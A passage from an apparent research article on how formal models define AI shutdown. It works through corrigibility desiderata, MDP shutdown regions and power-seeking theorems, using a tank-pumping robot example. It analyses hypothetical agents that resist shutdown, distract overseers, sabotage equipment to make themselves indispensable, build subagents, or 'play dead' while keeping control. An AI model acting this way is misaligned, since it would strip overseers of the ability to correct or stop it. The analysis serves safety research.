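# Keeping a shut-down agent off while the world goes on: how formal models define shutdown

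## The shutdown problem and Markov decision processes

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that lets people turn it off and is otherwise useful. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent whose goal is to manufacture cars will make fewer of them if someone switches it off, so keeping people away from the switch serves its goal, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, cites theoretical work from 2008 to 2024 that gives reasons to expect this incentive across a wide range of goals.

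Much of that work consists of mathematical models and proofs. A proof that an agent will resist, accept or seek shutdown holds only within its model, and the model has to define what it means for the agent to be off. Published models define this quite differently.

The term "corrigibility" and the first formal model of the problem come from a 2015 workshop paper. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of correction from outside. They give four informal criteria:

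1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

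Soares and colleagues chose shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small test case for other forms. They did not expect anyone to attach their buttons to real machines. They also thought two easy answers were inadequate. Penalties for deception or for blocking the button leave the agent with an incentive to resist shutdown, so it looks for ways to do so that the penalties do not cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal is also not enough, in their view, though this idea later became the basis of the off-switch game. In that game, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises it, the agent treats a shutdown request as evidence about what a human wants.

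Later authors have narrowed the problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press, because an agent about to do great harm might do well to encourage its own shutdown. He also doubts that the incentive to resist shutdown is as general as the literature suggests. Staying on may help an agent with one goal, but it can have several, possibly including respect for human preferences. This objection concerns how often real agents would resist and doesn't settle what a model should mean by "off".

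### A model with three timesteps

In the 2015 model, the agent acts only twice. It first takes an action a₁ from a finite set A₁, and the programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent makes a single observation o, which shows whether they pressed it, and then takes an action a₂ from a finite set A₂. The probability p(o; a₁) of each observation depends on the first action, so the agent can influence the chance of a press. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent works backwards, finding the best a₂ for every combination of a₁ and o, then picking the a₁ with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

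Soares and colleagues assemble U from two parts. The programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want is U_N (N for normal), and they do not trust it. The other part, U_S, rewards shutting down. The combined function should meet five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause one.
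4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to apply U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. In the simplest version, U_S is worth c_high if the agent's final action is a shutdown and some lower number if it is not. Any c_high above the lower number makes the agent shut down after a press, but the size of c_high also affects whether the agent tries to prevent or provoke a press. Suppose that an undisturbed run is worth 10 by U_N, that the programmers will press with probability 0.5, and that the agent can give up 1 unit of U_N to distract them, which cuts the probability to 0.1. If c_high is 0, leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and distracting them is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If c_high is 20, leaving them alone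 is worth 15, but giving up the same unit to provoke a press with probability 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. If c_high is 10, the agent does best by leaving them alone. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an action that reduces U_N and makes a press less likely becomes attractive when c_high is below some threshold, and that one that reduces U_N and makes a press more likely becomes attractive when c_high is above some threshold.

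*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the same balance over many timesteps, in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car made before people press a "stop petrol car production" button, loses 2 for each one made afterwards, and earns 1 for each electric car throughout. If the agent can lobby at all, it diverts some production into delaying the press. When the reward for electric cars after the press is raised to 1.5, the agent still lobbies for delay. At exactly 2 it stops lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

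Armstrong's utility indifference technique computes this balance automatically by adding to U_S a correction, f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁], which makes the two branches equally valuable in expectation. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after a press, but also that it will not accept any loss of U_N to make its successors obey the button. The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. If a coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, because this raises its expected utility given no press from 5 to 10.

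### "Off" as a second utility function

The 2015 model represents shutdown as a label on some of the final actions and as the function U_S, which replaces U_N once the agent has observed the button press. It doesn't require a state in which the agent is off. In the theorem on obedience, an agent that observes a press still chooses a₂, exactly as a maximiser of U_S would.

The model ends after a₂ in the same way whether the agent shut down or ignored the button. It has no fourth timestep in which the agent could start up again, so it doesn't specify that the agent stays off. A proof that the agent satisfies the first desideratum therefore covers only one action.

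Holtman's factory example applies the same construction to an agent that keeps acting over time. He replaces the two utility functions with reward functions, R_N and R_S, which score each step separately, and R_S applies at every step after the button is pressed. The agent then builds electric cars for the rest of the factory's 25-step life. This suits a button meant only to stop the production of petrol cars, but the agent is still running. A different R_S could reward idleness, and the agent would then stay idle for as long as idling scored best and R_S remained intact. Holtman also describes a universe in which no agent design is corrigible, because an unstoppable weasel gets into the agent's computing core, chews the wiring and scrambles the reward function.

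Soares and colleagues assume a ready-made U_S, an assumption they call unrealistic. An agent that runs on a single computer and has barely affected the outside world could shut down by saving its state to disk and cutting the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building controls heavy machinery. Stopping all of it at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work would require parts of the agent to run for hours or days. When they allow for subagents, they also have to let U_S depend on a₁, since the original hardware may be switched off while a successor built earlier keeps running.

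### States, transitions and values

To represent an agent after shutdown, a model needs time to continue past the press. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts, roughly in the notation of Thomas and Okal (2015), in *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes*, are these:

- State, s ∈ S: the situation at one timestep.
- Action, a ∈ A: one of the choices open to the agent.
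- Transition probability, P(s′ | s, a): the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- Reward, R_t: the number the agent receives at timestep t.
- Policy, π(a | s): the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.
- Discount factor, γ between 0 and 1: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size.
- Value, V_π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | S₀ = s, π]: the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s under policy π.

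The word "Markov" refers to the restriction that, under P, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A button press ten steps ago can therefore affect what happens now only if the current state carries some trace of it, so a modeller who wants the agent to remain off has to record the press in the state. The 2015 model does not need this, because its utility function takes the entire history as input. Holtman reconciles the two approaches by stipulating that every world state contains a complete record of the states before it.

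According to *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), a discount factor γ is equivalent to an independent chance of 1 − γ at every step that the agent drops permanently into a "death" state with no reward. The agent survives t steps with probability γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to a reward t steps away. At γ = 0.99, the agent lasts 100 steps on average. The chance of death is the same whatever the agent does, so it creates no incentive to resist. With a shutdown button, however, the agent's actions can change the probability of shutdown.

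Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, already has a way to end a run. Thomas and Okal define a terminal absorbing state as one in which the agent has only one action, which leads back to the same state and earns zero reward. They call a state terminal if every transition from it leads to that absorbing state, also with zero reward. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many decision problems represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself.

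Whether the agent stays in the off state forever or visits it only once affects the value of shutdown when that state carries a nonzero reward r. If the agent stays forever and collects r at each step, shutdown is worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), or 100r at γ = 0.99. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead use a terminal state that the agent visits only once, so shutdown is worth r.

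A set of states C can also be absorbing, which means that for every state s in C and every action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the next states s′ inside C add up to 1. The process can move within C but cannot leave. An absorbing set lets a modeller represent an agent that is off while things around it change, which a single absorbing state does not allow.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent has no direct access to the state and receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The agent must act on what it has observed, for instance by keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses this setting for a shutdown model in which "off" is a condition of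 the world. Its action OFF leads with certainty from any hidden state to an absorbing null state with reward 0 forever. In a POMDP the agent may be unsure whether anyone has pressed the button, whereas in the 2015 model the agent learns of the press without error from its one observation.

### What the modeller has to decide

A theorem about shutdown depends on three things that the vocabulary of Markov decision processes doesn't specify: which states count as off, what keeps the agent in them, and what the rest of the world does while the agent is off.

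Any subset of S can serve as the off states, so the modeller has to judge which states to include. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the event that the agent and all its subagents have shut down, since an agent that built disobedient subagents may decide to obey but fail to shut them down. A modeller who looks only at the original hardware would count that case as a success. Under a stricter standard, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows, a state is safe only if the agent has shut down harmlessly there. This would exclude a state where a crane has been left with its load over a street.

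A shut-down agent can stay off because of the transition probabilities or because of its own choices. If every action available in an off state leads to another off state, the agent stays off whatever its reward function. If some action would switch it back on and its policy avoids that action, the agent stays off only while its rewards favour doing so. An absorbing null state provides the stronger guarantee by assumption, but does not specify what would enforce it in the physical world, for example by preventing a subagent from restarting the agent that created it.

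The null state also records nothing about the world after shutdown, so the reward is 0 whether the half-finished building stands or falls on the neighbours. Setting that reward to 0 affects how the agent behaves before shutdown. If every other state has a positive reward, an agent that maximises value will delay shutdown for as long as it can, and if every other state has a negative reward, it will seek shutdown at once. Holtman's transition probabilities cover everything in the universe, including people and weather, so the world keeps changing whatever the agent does, but they don't separately describe how it would change with the agent gone.

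Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add such an account to the ordinary MDP. In addition to a transition matrix for each action, their model has a matrix P_∅, which gives the probabilities of the next state when no agent is deployed. They use it to calculate the value of the world without the agent under the designer's reward function. P_∅ describes a world in which the designer never deployed the agent. If the agent ran for a year and then stopped, the world would also contain whatever it had built. A modeller who wants to use P_∅ after shutdown must therefore include those things in the starting state, and must also decide whether any subagents among them are still acting.

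## What a shutdown region must satisfy: a worked example

A modeller can represent the agent's status separately from the rest of the world by writing each state as a pair, (status, w). The status is on or off, and w describes everything else, such as the half-finished building, the weather and the people nearby. The shutdown region, the set of states in which the agent counts as switched off, is then every pair whose status is off. Unlike a null state, this region contains one state for every condition the world can be in.

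### Three conditions

Three restrictions on the transition probabilities make the region a lasting shutdown in a world that carries on. Each has to hold for every world state w and every action a:

1. Persistence: Σ_w′ P((off, w′) | (off, w), a) = 1. This makes the region an absorbing set.
2. Inertness: P(s′ | (off, w), a) = P(s′ | (off, w), b) for every other action b and every next state s′. Swapping one action for another makes no difference.
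3. Exogenous evolution: P(w′ | (off, w), a, still off) = K(w′ | w). As long as the agent stays off, the world changes according to a law K, which the modeller has to supply and in which a does not appear.

Together they give a single formula:

P((off, w′) | (off, w), a) = K(w′ | w) for every action a.

Persistence and exogenous evolution imply inertness, because the right-hand side of the combined formula contains no action. Persistence and inertness imply that the world follows some law that the agent's actions don't affect, but don't determine which law. Both hold, for example, in a world that stops changing at shutdown, where K(w | w) = 1. Exogenous evolution requires the modeller to specify K, and whether that K is right depends on facts about the building or the weather. The no-agent matrix P_∅ of Marklund and colleagues is a natural candidate for K.

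### Exogenous states

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the parts of an environment that an agent doesn't control, though for reasons unrelated to shutdown. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a controller for a mobile phone network. The controller's reward falls as the number of customers with too little bandwidth rises, but that number also depends on news, special events and traffic accidents. The controller therefore needs many trials to find out whether a change of settings helped.

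Dietterich and colleagues split each state into an exogenous part x, which the agent cannot influence, and an endogenous part e, which it may influence. The transition probabilities then factor as

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

Suppose that the reward is a sum in which one term depends on x alone. The value then splits into a sum too, and its exogenous part satisfies

V_exo(x) = m(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′) | x],

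where m(x) is the average exogenous reward in x. Dietterich and colleagues prove this for a finite number of steps. The equation contains no maximum over actions, since there is nothing to choose, and a policy that is best for the remaining rewards is best for the whole problem.

In a shutdown region that meets the three conditions, the entire world is in the position of x. The post-shutdown value is the expected discounted reward, by the agent's own reward function, from the moment of shutdown on. It satisfies an equation of the same form,

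V_off(w) = R(off, w) + γ Σ_w′ K(w′ | w) V_off(w′),

and once the agent is off, no policy can change it.

The agent's actions never affect x in the network example, whereas a shutdown region only requires that they not affect the world while the agent is off. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes a dam operator who releases an amount of water a at each step. The water level l then changes according to l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t − a_t, where q is the net inflow from rain, evaporation and other natural causes. The operator controls the level but not the inflow. If the operator leaves and the gates stay shut, a is 0 at every later step, and the level follows l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t. The level and inflow together now evolve independently of the operator's actions, so shutdown has moved the level from the controlled part of the state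 to the exogenous part.

Even the inflow is only approximately exogenous. A fuller reservoir may have a larger surface and lose more water to evaporation, so the operator affects q a little. Maran and colleagues point out that the assumption holds for a reservoir with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation compared with the inflow from its tributaries.

Other papers restrict the exogenous part differently. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the exogenous input independently at random at every step, so today's rain contains no information about tomorrow's. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) allows correlation over time but assumes that exogenous factors don't influence the reward. That assumption is reasonable for background noise on a camera image, but in a shutdown region it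 would make describing the world pointless, because the agent would value every future after shutdown equally, as it does with a null state.

The modeller also needs a way to obtain K. Because exogenous inputs don't depend on the agent, a single record of them can be replayed to evaluate any policy, as Liang, Cheng and colleagues observe in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026). A modeller could use ten years of rainfall records to compute what the water level at the dam would have been with no operator. The calculation requires a formula for how the level responds to inflow and releases, and *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) likewise assumes that the agent knows this part of the dynamics. Liang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, an agent that never explores can keep losing reward at a constant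 rate. So a modeller can't learn how an unpumped tank behaves from records of one that a robot has always pumped, unless they also know the tank's mechanics.

Papers on shutdown contain other pieces of the combined formula. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* defines its safe states as a set that the agent cannot leave, which is the persistence condition. The papers on exogenous states model a world that changes by its own law, but they include no off switch. None of these papers requires persistence, inertness and exogenous evolution together in a shutdown region, so the combined formula is a synthesis of the two literatures and not a published definition.

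### A robot that keeps a tank dry

A robot pumps water out of a storage tank. It receives a reward of 1 at each step while the tank is dry and 0 once it has flooded, and a flooded tank stays flooded. Pumping always prevents a flood but subtracts 0.4 from the reward at each step. While the robot is on, it always pumps. Without pumping, heavy rain floods the tank with probability p = 0.1 at each step. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

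Running is worth 0.6 at every step for ever, or 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose that the tank is dry and that people offer the robot its off switch once. If it refuses, it runs for good. The robot maximises its expected discounted reward, so it accepts if being off is worth more than 6. The answer depends on how the model continues after the switch:

| After the switch | Value of off | Robot's choice |
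|---|---|---|
| Null state with reward 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| World freezes with the tank dry | 10 | Accepts |
| Unpumped tank floods with probability 0.1 per step | 5.26 | Refuses |
| As above, but the robot may restart before the rain | 6.22 | Accepts |
| As above, but the robot may restart only after the rain | 5.76 | Refuses |
| "Off" robot can still close a valve | 10 | Accepts |

The robot, the tank and the reward function are the same in every row. In the frozen world, the tank stays dry without pumping, so the robot collects 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also uses freezing in its multi-round game, where the state after shutdown is absorbing and has a fixed utility per step.

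The third row is the only one that meets all three conditions with a K that describes the rain. Under K, a dry tank stays dry with probability 0.9 and floods with probability 0.1, and a flooded tank stays flooded. A flooded tank is worth 0, so the value V of a dry tank satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The robot refuses, as it does with a null state, but it would sacrifice rewards worth only about 0.74 to avoid the real consequences of being off, compared with up to 6 to avoid the null state.

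A low enough flood risk reverses the choice. A step without pumping saves 0.4, but with probability p the robot loses a dry tank, which would be worth 6 from the next step on and therefore 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 now. The saving equals the expected loss when 0.4 = 5.4p, so p = 2/27, or about 0.074. The robot prefers to be off below that probability and to run above it. If the running robot could also stand idle, it would do so at low flood risks. Running would then be worth at least as much as lasting shutdown, and the robot would be indifferent to the switch.

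The threshold also depends on how much the robot discounts the future. For a discount factor γ, it is 2(1 − γ)/(3γ). At γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.007, so a robot that cares more about the distant future refuses the switch even if an unpumped tank would survive for more than a hundred steps on average. At γ = 0.5 it rises to 2/3.

The null state causes a further distortion when the reward function includes things that have nothing to do with the robot. Suppose a nearby garden adds 1 to the reward at every step, whether or not the robot runs and whether or not the tank floods. This is a purely exogenous reward, worth 10 in total. If the world goes on after shutdown, running is worth 16 and being off about 15.26. The difference is still 0.74 because an exogenous reward adds the same amount to every policy, which is the splitting result of Dietterich and colleagues. With a null state, running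 is worth 16 and being off is worth 0, so the garden gives the robot a much stronger incentive to avoid shutdown, even though the robot does nothing to maintain it.

Now let the garden be diseased and contribute −1 at every step. If the world goes on after shutdown, running is worth −4 and being off about −4.74, so the robot still refuses the switch. With a null state, being off is worth 0, so the robot seeks shutdown. The model then stops counting the garden's losses, even though switching off does not help the garden.

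### A robot that restarts

Persistence fails if the robot may come back on. Suppose that while it is off, it restarts with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever action it takes, and that it wakes early enough to pump before the rain arrives. Once awake, it runs for good. Its actions in the off state still make no difference, and the rain still follows K as long as it stays off. The value of being off satisfies

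V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V),

which gives V = 3.7/0.595, or about 6.22. The robot now accepts a switch that it would refuse if off were lasting. It saves the cost of pumping while it is off, and because it wakes half the time before the rain comes, its risk of a flood in each off step is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.074. Any restart probability above 7/27, or about 0.26, is enough to bring the risk below that threshold.

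Two modellers who both wrote "restarts with probability 0.5" could reach opposite conclusions about whether this robot resists shutdown, because the result depends on the order of events within a step. If the rain comes first and the robot can restart only afterwards, each off step again carries the full flood risk of 0.1. The value of being off is then about 5.76, and the robot refuses shutdown. It would refuse at any restart probability, because even if it were certain to restart after one step, it would get only 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86.

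A designer who checked only whether the robot accepts the switch would count the early restart as a success. If the robot could also press the switch itself after every restart, it would keep doing so, because alternating between shutdown and restart is worth about 6.90. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a more deceptive case, "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe one, but the agent can leave it.

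An agent with quite different aims can also treat temporary and lasting shutdown differently. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse a robot that tries to preserve people's power to reach their goals. They find that it would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end its help. A model with a single off state for both pausing and destruction could not produce this difference.

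### A robot that is off in name only

Inertness fails if the robot's status is off but its actions still have effects. Suppose the robot, while off, can close a valve to keep the rain out for one step without losing any reward. It closes the valve at every step, so the tank never floods and being off is worth 10. Persistence holds, because the status never changes back to on. But no single K describes the tank, because the flood probability is 0 if the robot closes the valve and 0.1 if it doesn't. In a persistent region, actions can't change the status, so any action that has an effect must affect the world, and exogenous evolution fails along with inertness.

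The equation for the post-shutdown value shows what has gone wrong. A maximum over actions returns to it:

V_off(w) = max_a [R(off, w) + γ Σ_w′ P((off, w′) | (off, w), a) V_off(w′)].

The robot is still solving a decision problem after it is switched off. It accepts shutdown readily because it gives up only the pump and keeps control of the tank. If closing the valve carried a penalty of 0.4 per step, being off would be worth 6, the same as running. The robot would then be indifferent to shutdown, and the switch would change only its label from "running" to "off". If closing the valve carried no penalty and the running robot could do it too, running and being off would both be worth 10, and the robot would again be indifferent.

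The robot also gets a value of 10 in the frozen world, so a modeller has to look at the transition probabilities to distinguish an agent that keeps control from a model in which nothing happens any more. Where these probabilities come from data, the method that Dietterich and colleagues use to find exogenous variables suggests a test. They estimate how much information the action and the endogenous state carry about the next exogenous state, given the current exogenous state, and require the estimate to be close to zero. In records of an agent that is off, a clearly positive estimate for its actions would show that they still affect the world. The test would not detect the agent's control over a valve it had not yet touched.

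### The world at the moment of shutdown

No policy can change V_off(w) after shutdown, but w depends on what happened before shutdown. The combined formula covers only transitions that start inside the region. For transitions into the region, the probabilities P((off, w′) | (on, w), a) may depend in any way on the agent's last action, and its earlier actions have already shaped w.

Some of w lies outside the agent's control. Suppose the weather is either calm or stormy and stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step. An unpumped tank never floods in calm weather and floods with probability 0.2 per step in a storm. Averaged over a long period, the risk is still 0.1 per step. But a dry tank is now worth about 7.32 if the robot shuts down in calm weather and about 4.34 if it shuts down in a storm. Running is still worth 6, so the robot accepts the switch in calm weather and refuses it in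 a storm. If it expects people to press the switch at some point, it also has a reason to influence when they do.

The robot can change other parts of w. Suppose p is 0.1 again and the robot can fit a drain that halves an unpumped tank's flood risk to 0.05. The drain raises the value of being off from 5.26 to about 6.90, so a robot that has fitted it accepts the switch. K has not changed. The world state now records whether there is a drain, and K assigns different probabilities to tanks with and without one. People would generally welcome such preparation, much as they would want a construction robot to secure its crane before it stops.

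The same freedom allows harmful preparation. Suppose the tank already has the drain, and its owners value outcomes exactly as the reward function does. They would switch the robot off, since that is worth 6.90 and letting it run is worth 6. But a robot with some further reason to keep running could rip out the drain and damage the tank until each step without pumping carries a flood risk of 0.5. Being off is then worth about 1.82, so the owners leave the robot on. The robot has neither touched the switch nor disobeyed anyone, and the shutdown region still satisfies persistence, inertness and exogenous evolution. *Human Control* calls this an agent making itself indispensable, and rules it out with a separate requirement on the agent's policy that shutdown must not leave people worse off, in expectation, than a neutral level.

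### Subagents

The robot could also prepare by building, before shutdown, a second pump that runs by itself. A modeller who counts this pump as part of the world records it in w, and under K a dry tank with a second pump then stays dry. All three conditions hold for the original robot. Being off is worth 6 if the reward function subtracts 0.4 for the second pump's work, and 10 if it subtracts only for the robot's own work.

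This works for any machine with a fixed policy. If the machine takes action b in world state w with probability σ(b | w), the modeller can average over its actions:

K(w′ | w) = Σ_b σ(b | w) P(w′ | w, b).

K includes the machine's choices without representing them separately. This would be true even if the machine ran an exact copy of the robot's program and did everything the robot would have done. The same is true of people's behaviour. For example, a flood risk of 0.1 is based on the assumption that nobody comes with buckets once the robot has stopped.

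Alternatively, the modeller can count the second pump as part of the agent, so that the status is off only when both machines have stopped, as in *Human Control*. The modeller must then keep track of what the agent creates, for example by listing active subagents in the state, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* warns that the creation of subagents may be difficult to quantify in practice. A drain is part of the world under any definition, and a running copy of the robot's program is hard to regard as anything but the agent. A pump with a float switch, which starts when the water rises, falls in between. If each keeps the tank dry, K is the same for all three.

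## Shutdown as a single terminal state

A modeller can avoid choosing a law K for the world after shutdown by collapsing the shutdown region into one state. The agent enters this state when someone presses the switch, whatever the tank or the weather is doing, and never leaves it. Being off then has a single value, and whether the agent resists or seeks shutdown depends on how the modeller sets that value.

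### Death with a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly. At each step AIXI receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, and predicts the next one from the history so far. The probabilities it assigns to the possible percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at that step, meaning that it receives no percept and never acts again.

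An alternative definition uses a death state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever whatever it does. Every policy provably has the same value under this definition as under the one based on missing probabilities, if the reward in the death state is 0. An agent with missing probabilities therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even though its program doesn't specify that value.

The sign of the other rewards then determines how the agent treats death. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

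With a null state, the diseased garden has this effect on the tank robot: it lowers the value of running from 6 to −4, so the robot seeks the switch. More generally, suppose a modeller adds a constant c to every running reward and the agent shuts down after T steps. The constant contributes

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the total. If c is positive, this sum grows with T, so the constant pays the agent for staying on. If c is negative, it charges the agent for staying on. For the tank robot the change of sign comes at c = −0.6, where running is worth exactly 0.

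If the off states carry rewards too, the shift applies to both on and off states and leaves the robot's choice unchanged, as it did when the garden's losses continued after shutdown. The same is true of a single off state with its own reward at every step, as long as the modeller shifts that reward along with the others. The choice becomes sensitive to the shift when the off reward is fixed at 0. Martin and colleagues also note that the death reward stays at 0 unless someone adds a death state and sets its reward explicitly.

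Martin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity might serve as a "tripwire". An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, ideally before it had improved itself to a dangerous level, and its designers would not have to specify or enforce any condition. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it would be difficult to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself. The tripwire also depends on the null state, because an agent that went on counting the world's negative rewards after its own end would gain nothing by destroying itself.

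An agent that has to learn about its environment also has the problem that it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI starts with equal belief in two environments that are identical except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it has survived 20 steps, the odds of the dangerous environment have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, even if that environment is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that people switched off and on again could learn something about being off, but an agent can't return from a terminal state.

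Other papers deliberately reward shutdown. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses an off state that ends the game. In one example, a large reward for entering that state makes even an agent without programming errors shut down when people would have preferred it to work. Goldstein and Robinson (2025) propose "shutdown-seeking AI", which would have its own shutdown as a goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also proposes rewarding an agent for being turned off.

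### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) let the reward for being off vary like that of any other state, instead of fixing it, and ask how many reward functions make shutdown the best choice. In their model, shutdown is a terminal state with its own reward, which the agent collects at every step once it is off. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the sensitivity that Martin and colleagues found disappears. A terminal state is a special case of a one-state loop, a state that at least one action leads straight back to, such as the middle of a room where a robot may stand idle.

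Suppose an agent can end up in the off state, a workshop or a garden, each a one-state loop, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these states in some order. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the state with reward 3, which is the off state in two of the six possible orders. Shutdown is therefore best for a third of the reward functions, and with 99 other loops instead of two, it would be best for one in a hundred. In this argument, the agent avoids the off state because the highest reward is usually somewhere else, not because it has a drive to survive.

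Turner and colleagues call the set of all permutations of a reward function its orbit. To generalise the example they use the long-run frequencies of states under a policy π,

d(s′) = lim_{γ→1} (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(S_t = s′ | π).

The average reward of a policy is the sum of d(s′)R(s′) over all states. For a policy that ends in a one-state loop, d is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. Suppose the agent can reach the off state and at least one other one-state loop. Turner and colleagues prove that, in the orbit of every reward function, at least as many permutations make it optimal to end up somewhere else as to end up off. If the agent can reach a third such loop, the statement is false with the two outcomes swapped.

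When shutdown is a terminal state, an agent cannot leave it, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. The result is weaker for an ordinary loop, which the agent can leave. For example, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay in the middle of the room forever, but it may well pass through.

These policies ignore anything temporary, and the result holds in the limit as γ goes to 1. Turner and colleagues also have a theorem for smaller discount factors, but it requires symmetries in the environment that they say are hard to satisfy. They leave open how often the policies that are optimal at a discount factor just below 1 match those that maximise average reward.

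They also define the power of a state, as the average over reward functions of the best value that the agent can obtain from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V* is the value under the best policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one such number. A state in which the agent can either stay or move to one neighbouring loop has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. In this sense, an agent that shuts down loses power because it can no longer choose between states.

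An action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Showing that shutdown reduces the agent's power is therefore not enough to prove that avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions, and the result on long-run frequencies needs its own proof.

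Turner and colleagues apply that result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. This state is a frozen world rather than a null state, and the model contains many such off states. The result concerns one given loop at a time. If the player is about to die by going left, going right is better under most permutations of a reward function, because thousands of other endings lie in that direction. Some of those endings may also be game-over screens, so the result implies that the player tends to avoid dying immediately, but not that it tends to stay alive for good.

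If a model has enough frozen off states, most ways of assigning rewards can favour shutdown. For example, an agent might have 100 frozen configurations in which it could shut down and only ten loops in which it could keep running. If all the rewards differ, the highest belongs to an off state in 100 of every 110 ways of assigning them. Turner and colleagues' general theorem, that policies which maximise average reward tend towards larger sets of long-run outcomes, implies the same tendency. The prediction that agents will resist shutdown therefore depends on the modeller merging the off states into one, or at least giving the agent more long-run outcomes when running than when shut down.

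### Counting when the world keeps moving

Turner and colleagues do not discuss a world that goes on changing after shutdown. The following argument is a derivation from their premises and not a published result. Suppose that the shutdown region satisfies persistence, inertness and exogenous evolution. The agent then has no choices once it is off, and the law K alone determines the long-run frequencies, d_off, from the moment of shutdown. (If different moments of shutdown led to different frequencies, there would be several such vectors.)

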